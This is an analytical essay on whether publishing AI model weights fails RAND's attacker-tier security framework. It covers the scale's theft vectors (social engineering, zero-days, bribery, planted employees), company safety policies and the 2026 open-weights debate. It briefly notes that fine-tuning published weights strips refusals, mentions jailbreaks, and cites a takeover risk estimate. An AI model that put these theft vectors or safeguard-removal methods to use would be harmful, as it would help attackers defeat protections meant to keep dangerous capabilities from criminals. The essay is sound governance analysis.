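# Open-weight release judged by which attackers would otherwise have to steal the model

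## Attacker tiers and security levels for model weights

An open-weight release publishes an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model can do, in a form that anyone can download. A developer that does not publish the weights keeps them on servers it controls and must protect them from theft. Stopping a foreign intelligence service requires very different defences from stopping a hobbyist, so security researchers have built scales that rank attackers by their ability to steal a model and defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop.

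Such scales deal with theft, but they seem to bear on publication too, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives away what a thief would have had to work for. Whether this makes publication a security failure is disputed. Much of the dispute depends on what is measured by one scale, from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), and on what RAND chose to leave out.

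### Weights, hosted access and publication

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. During training, the developer runs the model on a very large set of examples, and a procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the weights towards an objective the developer has set. The weights fit into a structure called the architecture. The architecture contains much less information than the weights, and many more employees need to know it, so it is harder to keep secret.

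The weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). Reproducing a model without stealing it requires the computing power, training data and know-how all over again, whereas someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and the architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a stolen training method is valuable only to a thief with the hardware, data and engineers to use it, while a thief who has the weights can immediately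 run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of his own choosing) without doing any research.

Most people who use AI models have hosted access, which means the model runs on servers the provider controls. They send inputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another, and they receive outputs but never the weights. The provider can therefore filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

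Publishing the weights changes this in three ways, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). First, anyone who downloads the weights can customise the model for a small fraction of the cost of training one, and can use that ability to remove its refusals and other safeguards. Second, the developer loses track of its users and cannot take the model back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so no single host could withdraw it. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented hardware. This matters a good deal to hospitals and banks that do not want to send data to a developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring what users do.

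Hosted access does not prevent all misuse. As NTIA acknowledges, users of closed models also get round safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through the API. Nor does publication put a model wholly beyond control, since large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take them down is more effective than it would be against a model on a laptop. There are also arrangements in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Still, the basic difference is that a provider can keep making decisions about a model's use under hosted access, but not after publishing the weights.

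### RAND's five attacker tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that contains the scale, was meant to give AI companies and policymakers a common vocabulary. A company might promise "strong security" for a dangerous model, and a legislator might demand it, but they could mean different things. The report addresses this by defining each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop.

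Nevo and colleagues rank attackers in five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. This single ranking combines an attacker's money, skill, team size, equipment and prior access to the target. Each category is defined by an operation that sets a rough upper limit, so it includes any operation of comparable or lesser capability.

| Tier | RAND's title | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
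|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with few resources and significant access |
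| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

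OC1 covers hobbyist hackers, as well as experienced hackers who try the same attack on thousands of targets in the hope that some will be vulnerable. OC2 covers individual professionals, and capable groups making a limited effort. OC3 covers world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups operate at OC4, and the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations of that size a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as their highest priorities.

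The tiers classify operations rather than the people who carry them out. The same hacker group can appear at OC2 or OC3, and the same government at OC4 or OC5, depending on how much it wants the target. The titles in the table only suggest who might be involved, so the definition applies wherever the two disagree.

OC3 is an awkward tier because it combines attackers who have little in common, such as a senior researcher with a grudge and a criminal gang abroad. The defences against them overlap only in part, but Nevo and colleagues group them because robust defence costs about the same in both cases.

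The tiers are also nested, meaning that each one includes by definition the capacities of all those below it. A syndicate can do whatever an amateur can, and a state can do whatever a syndicate can. This is an acknowledged simplification, and the lines between tiers divide a continuum. But nesting makes it possible to rate a defence by the strongest attacker it stops. Without it, a defence that stopped a strong attacker might let a weaker one through.

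### How the scale was built

The main evidence is expert judgement. The team interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from tricking an employee into giving up a password, through wiretaps and bribery, to armed break-in. The team included a vector if there was evidence that somebody had carried it out, if several experts said this had happened out of public view, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was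 new but likely.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier, on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. Five of the 38 rows show the pattern.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
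| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (training an agent who then gets hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A defence against an attack vector belongs to the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly use that vector, where "feasibly" means a score above 1. Defences against deceiving staff therefore start at the first level, those against single zero-days at the second, bribery at the third, planted employees at the fourth, and soldiers at the fifth. Of the 38 vectors in the table, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is between OC2, the lone professional, and OC3, the syndicate or insider.

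Each score concerns a single operation against a single target. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences, plus any special defence the attack was aimed at. "Success" means a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a 5 for social engineering means that a criminal gang has a better than 80 percent chance of taking such a step, not of stealing the model. The score also reflects the most capable actor in the tier for that attack and accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to bear the cost and risk.

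The scores are also uncertain because most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave only ranges or remarks. Each published figure is what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. Experts agreed more about the weaker tiers than about OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because several of those interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues think it prudent to allow that the table understates the threat.

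The team settled the final lists of measures through further rounds with the experts rather than by applying the sorting rule mechanically. One reason was that security specialists want several independent layers of defence in case one fails, and a table of single attacks cannot show how many layers are enough.

### The five security levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the tiers number for number, and each includes the measures of the levels beneath it.

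A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 attackers, who are hobbyists or attack indiscriminately. SL1 consists of measures that a competent small company takes anyway: using reputable cloud providers, requiring two-step logins, updating software promptly, and recording who opened what.

SL2 can likely stop most OC2 attacks, such as those by a professional hacker looking for an easy target. The weights are now kept on servers and never on laptops, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the system is considered secure. SL2 does not cover insiders, so they are among the biggest risks at this level.

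SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees (OC3). At this level, the developer must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or knowledge. The developer reduces the number of people authorized to access the weights, requires them to use software that hinders copying, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights.

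SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies (OC4). At critical points, the defender relies on hardware instead of software for protection, for example by physically limiting how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The number of independent security layers rises to four, and the company's own researchers work noticeably more slowly.

SL5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Except where customers are using the model, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, with protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets and eight independent layers of security. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and that a company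 would probably need help from the national security community.

By definition, a system at SL3 can *likely* thwart OC3 operations, while systems at SL2 and SL4 can likely thwart only *most* operations of the matching tier. The SL5 definition is weaker still, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The experts consulted disagreed widely about this end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system would ever be much of a hurdle to an OC5 operation.

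*Securing AI Model Weights* warns that if many operations of one tier are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single attempt. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent, twenty attempts bring the total to about 64 percent. Real attempts on one system are not independent, since a defence that stopped one attempt will probably stop the next, so the true figure may well be lower. But some tiers are likely to involve more operations than others, and a security level doesn't include an estimate of how many to expect.

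RAND still uses the framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the tiers and levels from the 2024 report, rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to show that they concern weights, and add a parallel set for research secrets. They intend the framework to be used to estimate what security an organisation would probably need if it wants to protect a particular asset against an adversary of a particular strength. They leave it to others to decide which assets deserve protection and against whom, as several AI companies do in safety policies that tie security requirements to what a model can do.

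### Where a published model stands

SL1 is the lowest level on the scale, and Nevo and colleagues consider it insufficient for reliable security against all but the most trivial attackers. Yet its first measure is that sensitive data remain internal, meaning that the developer expects and trusts its employees to keep such data on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud accounts. SL1 also requires the developer to encrypt the weights, restrict access to the relevant groups of employees, and log which account opened the weights and when. A developer that has put the weights on a public download page does none of this for the published copy. An OC1 attacker, who has several days and $1,000, can obtain that copy without spending either, though running a large model may cost him money.

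The report's 38 attack vectors do not include downloading a public file. The closest is organisationally approved access, in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly give an outsider access to sensitive material, often covertly and sometimes for payment. The experts scored this at 1 for OC1 and OC2 and at 5 for OC5. Publishing the weights gives everyone access, including amateurs, who could not ordinarily expect a company's leaders to grant it.

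A published model thus falls below the lowest level of the scale, and anyone who wants a label for that position has to invent one, such as "SL0". This is not necessarily the worst possible mark, given how RAND defines the scale's scope. RAND excludes models whose weights are not deemed critical to secure. It notes that securing particular copies of a model that is already public no longer has any value. It devotes one sentence to whether future models should be published, saying that the decision should take into account whether their risks justify controlling access to them.

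A security level becomes a target for the developer only after someone has judged that a model is worth guarding, and against which attackers. The tiers and scores do not supply that judgement. Nevo and colleagues list some of the factors in it: what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available by other means. They describe the debate over how far different models need securing, if at all, as lively, and do not take a position.

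RAND's report is also limited to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and excludes misuse of a model through its legitimate interface. A hosted model's weights could therefore have SL5 protection even if the provider's poor filters let a paying customer use the model to do harm.

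## The argument that publication fails against the weakest attacker

RAND left published models out of its framework, but the framework can be used to argue against publication, because a developer that publishes a model gives it to hobbyists as well as to foreign intelligence services. Hardly anyone has written this argument in terms of attacker tiers. People who worry about publication usually speak of terrorists, criminals or "bad actors", and using the tiers makes their reasoning more exact.

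### The argument in steps

1. A security level names the strongest tier of attacker that a model's protection is likely to stop.
2. The tiers are nested, so protection that fails against OC1 also fails against OC2, OC3, OC4 and OC5.
3. Anyone can download a published model, including an OC1 attacker, so a published model stops no tier.
4. Suppose that a model has some capability that makes it necessary to keep the weights from OC1 attackers at least. The model then requires SL1 or higher.
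5. Publishing that model breaks the requirement, whether the requirement is SL1 or SL5.

Let *L* be the highest attacker tier that a model's protection stops, with *L* = 0 if it stops none, and let *R* be the level of protection the model requires. Protection is adequate when *L* ≥ *R*. A published model has *L* = 0, so publication is acceptable only when *R* = 0, meaning the developer doesn't need to keep the weights from anyone.

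The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts the first four steps must accept the fifth. But step 4 is an assumption that does not come from the scale, and the conclusion depends on it. Someone who thinks a particular model needs no guarding can accept the whole argument and still publish that model.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the tiers being nested, because attackers in every tier can download a published file directly. Nesting only makes one event look like five defeats. Whether it matters that a state can download the model depends on whether the state would have had it by then anyway, which is a separate dispute.

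Step 3 is only about possession of the weights and leaves open what an amateur can do with them. For an unrestricted download, it is hard to deny, however well the developer guards its own servers. RAND treats a less secure copy of the weights as an independent path for an attacker, so excellent security elsewhere does not make up for it. A public download page is the extreme case of a less secure copy.

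Step 5 depends on an ambiguity in the word "requirement". A rule that a developer must protect its weights at SL3 might only require the developer to secure whatever weights it chooses to keep private. Publication would then end the duty without breaching it, just as someone who gives a car away no longer has to lock it. The rule might instead require the developer to make sure that criminals do not get the weights, and only this reading supports the argument.

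Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contains an example of the second kind. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has some capability, certain protections must be in place. In the example, the capability is advising a malicious actor well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer with such a model must store it where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, a level of security that roughly matches RAND's SL3. If the developer can't do this, it should not deploy or even store the model. The essay also groups publication with poor security because both let outsiders undo a model's refusal training, which makes even a safeguard that no prompt could defeat useless.

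### The consistency claim

According to this argument, a developer cannot consistently publish a model and hold that it must be guarded from criminals. Publishing it commits the developer to the view that the model needs no protection even from amateurs.

This is a strong claim, but it applies to fewer developers than one might expect, because companies guard weights for more than one reason. RAND distinguishes the long-standing commercial motive from the newer concern for public security. If a company kept a model secret because it cost a hundred million dollars to train, and later decides it would earn more by giving the model away, it has changed its business plan without contradicting itself. It can waive that protection because the protection existed for its own benefit, which is not true of security meant to protect other people.

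A developer can guard its weights closely while it tests the model and publish them once the tests are done without contradicting itself, if the reason for guarding them has lapsed. The claim therefore applies to a developer that says the weights would be dangerous in criminal hands, still believes it, and publishes them anyway.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article published by Tech Policy Press in August 2026, makes a broader demand for consistency. It proposes that the law require companies to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they make the "separate business decision" to release the weights. This would close the gap left by a duty of care over stored weights, because a company could no longer escape its duty by giving the model away. The proposal is also weaker than the argument from tiers, because it sets the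 acceptable level of risk but not how companies must reach it. A developer could satisfy it and still publish a model by first removing a dangerous ability.

### What publication makes permanent

If a company keeps a model at SL1 and learns that the model is more dangerous than expected, it can move the weights to more secure storage, which will help unless somebody has already stolen them. Once the company has published the weights, better security no longer helps. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary between closed and open models at the point where the weights become public, and concludes that everything a developer does before that point matters more.

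A developer that hosts its own model can cut off access to it after release. In June 2026, an export-control order restricted access by nationality to two Claude models made by Anthropic, an American company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found the rule impractical to enforce across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Anthropic thought the order disproportionate, and it may have been right, but it was able to comply. No developer could have done so with a model that other people had already downloaded.

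Because it can no longer monitor use, a developer that publishes the weights also loses evidence about whether the model needs guarding, which is the question in step 4. Records of attempted misuse are among the best evidence on that question. A provider of hosted access collects them routinely, but a developer that has published the weights learns of misuse only when somebody else detects it. It therefore lacks much of the evidence that would show whether publication, which it cannot reverse, was a mistake.

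Weak attackers also benefit from one another's work. NTIA points out that someone who has fine-tuned the safeguards out of a published model can freely distribute the altered version. Once one competent person has done this, amateurs can download the result without needing any skill in fine-tuning.

The third loss concerns dangers unknown at release. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model that seems harmless in testing may turn out to have a dangerous ability when someone prompts or fine-tunes it differently or gives it better tools. Developers usually guard against this with a buffer, adding protection when tests suggest that a capability is close rather than waiting until it is plainly there. A developer that hosts the model can correct a buffer that proves too small, but one that has published the weights cannot, and attackers can also take advantage of every later improvement in ways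 of using the model.

This is a reason to test open-weight models with special care, but on the whole developers do not. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they had designed for such models. One family met all four, and most met none. The reviewers chose the criteria themselves, so a poor score does not prove that a model is dangerous. But the results do mean that few publishers have the kind of evidence that an irreversible decision seems to call for.

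We can estimate how much irreversibility should count by comparing the value of publishing now with the value of waiting. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit *B*, and that with probability *q* the model has a hidden danger that would cause harm *H*. Suppose also that waiting would reveal any such danger but reduce the benefit by *d*. Publishing now is worth *B* − *qH*. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*)(*B* − *d*), since the developer publishes later only if it finds no danger. Waiting is better when *q*(*H* − *B*) > (1 − *q*)*d*. If the chance of a hidden danger is 5 percent and waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is better when the possible harm exceeds about 2.9 times the benefit.

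The calculation assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting. If another year of hosted access would reveal nothing new, the developer accepts the disadvantages of delay without reducing the risk. Irreversibility is a reason to examine a model carefully before publishing it, but it does not show that the model is dangerous, so it cannot establish step 4 by itself.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

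The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

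The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first version had 25 signatures, including those of Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. By 27 July Google and OpenAI had also signed. Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one, create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared data and to avoid "premature restrictions".

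The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They give three reasons for publishing anyway. Defenders who face attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability. Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because attackers can still breach it and it can fail in ways that outsiders never see. And relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

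None of this affects the first three steps of the argument. The remark about breaches shows that a hosted model's protection is imperfect, but RAND's scale already allows for that. A criminal syndicate may well be able to steal a model secured at SL2, but an amateur likely can't, whereas an amateur can download a published model. The point about defenders is more serious, because it suggests that the good done by publication might outweigh the harm, which is a reason to resist step 4. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That policy is sensible where a regulator can correct a mistake after the harm appears. It is harder to defend for published models, because nobody can withdraw a model after it has been used to cause the harm.

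Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had not signed, and he replied on the company's website on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or domestic repression. His second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones in this second area, because guardrails are hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them.

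Despite these grounds for taking publication seriously, Amodei does not conclude that governments should forbid it. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would achieve little, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to agree to them. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because China has its own interest in preventing them.

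Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. But he wants tests to settle the matter before each release, and he mentions research that may make open-weight models safer. He therefore leaves step 4 of the argument open until someone has examined the model.

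Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander, an essayist who writes often about AI safety, calls Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Someone who supports open-weight models only if they have no dangerous capabilities may soon support very few of the best ones.

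Critics have also asked Anthropic to be consistent. When the export-control order hit its own models in June, the company objected that the capability in question was widely available elsewhere, for instance from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web observes that the letter makes much the same argument for open weights, that restricting one kind of model does not remove the capability and only takes access away from people who obey the rules. The parallel is fair for availability but not for irreversibility, because the models Anthropic was defending were hosted, and it had just shown that it could turn them off.

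### Where safety organisations stand

The argument seems to have no organised following among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights and that he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work, though he admits he may have missed some. A few have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they present this as collateral damage. Few texts mention both open weights and RAND's levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short recruiting page for people who might work on the problem, summarises SL1 to SL5 and adds that most known frontier models from China are "completely open weight and unprotected", but it does not argue that their developers should have protected them.

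Alexander himself is neutral, largely for political reasons. He expects published models to help criminals before they help anyone cause a catastrophe, and he expects the public to then demand action and governments to respond with a ban. He thinks campaigning for one now would use up goodwill and fail. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing quickly, so a large attack might become possible before a small one has served as a warning.

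His plan also can't undo a release. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded, along with any better ways of using them found in the meantime. The remaining damage is limited if governments react to a model that makes attacks slightly easier, but not if they react only after much more capable models have been released.

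The hardest test of step 4 comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its author estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if such models stayed closed and well safeguarded. The estimate is very uncertain and rests mainly on a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thinks the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the harms. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and expects open weights to lower it by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

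Few people will share all of those numbers, but the essay shows that even a very dangerous model doesn't necessarily have to be withheld. Step 4 requires an overall judgement of harms and benefits, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about that judgement. The author would press a company that broke its own rule against releasing models at this level of capability, but he would not campaign for such a rule. So he accepts the consistency claim but rejects the premise that would make it apply to everyone.

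### Theft by one state and publication to everyone

Counting the tiers of attacker that can get the model doesn't show how many people end up with it. If a leading state steals weights that the developer kept at SL3, there is one new holder, but after publication there may be thousands.

| | Theft by a state | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| New holders | One, at least at first | Anyone who downloads the weights, defenders included |
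| Does the developer know? | Perhaps not for years | Yes, and it chose the date |
| Can new holders remove safeguards? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer recall the weights? | No | No |
| Can it still monitor other users? | Yes, those with hosted access | Only those who keep using its servers |

On this comparison, neither publication nor theft can be reversed. They differ in how many people end up holding the weights, which after a theft depends on whether the thief passes them on. The nearest precedent is how states treat zero-day software flaws. RAND cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue for years before the public did. It also cites a 2017 RAND study that found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its detection by an outside party. But states don't always manage to keep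 these secrets. Chinese hacking groups acquired another NSA exploit, EpMe, and used it at least four years before anyone discovered that they had it, and in 2017 a leak known as Vault 7 exposed a large collection of exploits held by the CIA.

Stolen weights may be harder to keep private than zero-days, or at least thieves may have less reason to try. A zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and repairs it, so its holder has a strong reason to keep it secret. A stolen model still works just as well after the theft becomes known. A state would hesitate to publish it, since its rivals would get it too, but it might share the model with its own companies or an allied group. Less disciplined thieves may not hesitate to publish. RAND counts one certain case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, a Meta language model in March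 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in January 2024. Such a leak has the same effect as publication, except that the developer did not choose it.

Saying that a publisher "concedes to every tier" is therefore accurate about access but misleading about severity, because it suggests that publication does all the harm of the worst theft plus the harm of four others. Publication is usually worse if the concern is criminals and terrorists, because it immediately gives them a model that a state would probably have kept to itself. A secret theft may be worse if the concern is a hostile state's military advantage, because that state gains the model while its other rivals, and the people who defend against it, do not.

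Amodei's ranking of his fears illustrates how little the scale has to do with this choice. He writes on Anthropic's site that whether a model has open weights is irrelevant to his main concern, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. Such a model could have the best protection against theft that RAND describes.

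## Capability thresholds and security requirements in company policies and law

The argument against publication depends on somebody deciding that attackers must not get a particular model. Several AI companies have tried to decide this in advance, in safety policies that describe dangerous abilities and the protection that a model with each ability should have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies. A company would have accepted the consistency claim if it wrote that publishing a model would break its requirement to secure that model against criminals. None of the policies discussed here contains such a rule, and Google's explicitly exempts publication. But some of them also require safeguards against misuse, which makes it very hard to publish a dangerous model.

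### The thresholds and the attackers they name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, had reached version 3.1 by April. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This section uses the 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from when the company still published its best models. All four policies have thresholds that cover biological weapons.

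| Policy | Biological threshold | Protection of the weights | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | Not mentioned |
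| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | "Security Level 2+" | Allowed if the benefits outweigh the risks |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | "High" security controls, not tied to an attacker tier | May require a new review |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process without human help | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | May require a new review |
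| Meta (2025), High | Gives significant help towards a catastrophic outcome | Access for a core research team only, with protection against hacking | No release unless safeguards lower the risk |

At Anthropic's lower threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher threshold, the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The SL4 figure is approximate because Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers who have not accepted the same safety rules, so developers bound by a credible set of rules would not have to count one another among those attackers.

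These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It does promise, at both thresholds, protection at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls and security measures. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment on the grounds that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused while others carried on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken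 their own commitments.

Google's "Security Level 2+" starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and simulated attacks by capable adversaries. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but not their specific lists of measures. Its framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

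Google stops at 2+ in biology because the people who would gain most from the model have few or moderate resources, and it doubts that they could match an OC3 group's skill at stealing it. It chose this level even though it thinks a leak could be highly damaging, since defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. The security level therefore depends on how well the likely misusers can steal. This makes sense for private weights, but it means that much of what keeps the model from these people is the difficulty of theft, which publication removes altogether.

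Anthropic made a related judgement in May 2025, when it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In the biological scenario behind the standard, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft, so the few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much. On this view, as in the comparison of theft with publication, the number of people who can use an unguarded model matters more than the skill of the most capable thief.

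OpenAI does not describe its attackers in RAND's terms. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not. Without that discussion, an outsider can tell that a model above the High threshold needs strong security, but not whether "strong" means protection against a lone hacker or an intelligence agency. The argument's steps about attacker tiers depend on this information.

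In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, neither of which is a company that sells models, published a comparable document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones. Developers may deploy green-zone models routinely, must use stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for yellow-zone models, and must suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. An unrestricted download hardly counts as controlled deployment, so a developer that followed the framework would probably have to keep a yellow-zone model's weights private. The framework is voluntary, so Chinese companies that publish their weights can ignore it.

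### A dangerous biological model that its developer wants to publish

Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model can guide a biology graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen, with far more success than the graduate would have without AI. The model would probably cross Anthropic's lower threshold, Google's biological threshold and OpenAI's High threshold. The developer keeps the weights under the security its policy requires, then proposes to publish them.

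Google's framework might allow it to publish the weights of a model above a threshold. Such weights are acceptable if they have the recommended security, if Google considers their security adequate for some other reason, or if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This last exception also applies to the models for which Google recommends SL4. Google can therefore guard a model's weights at first and publish them later without breaking its own policy. In the notation of the argument about attacker tiers, the required level *R* is 2+ while the model is private and falls to zero if Google decides that publication would do more good than harm.

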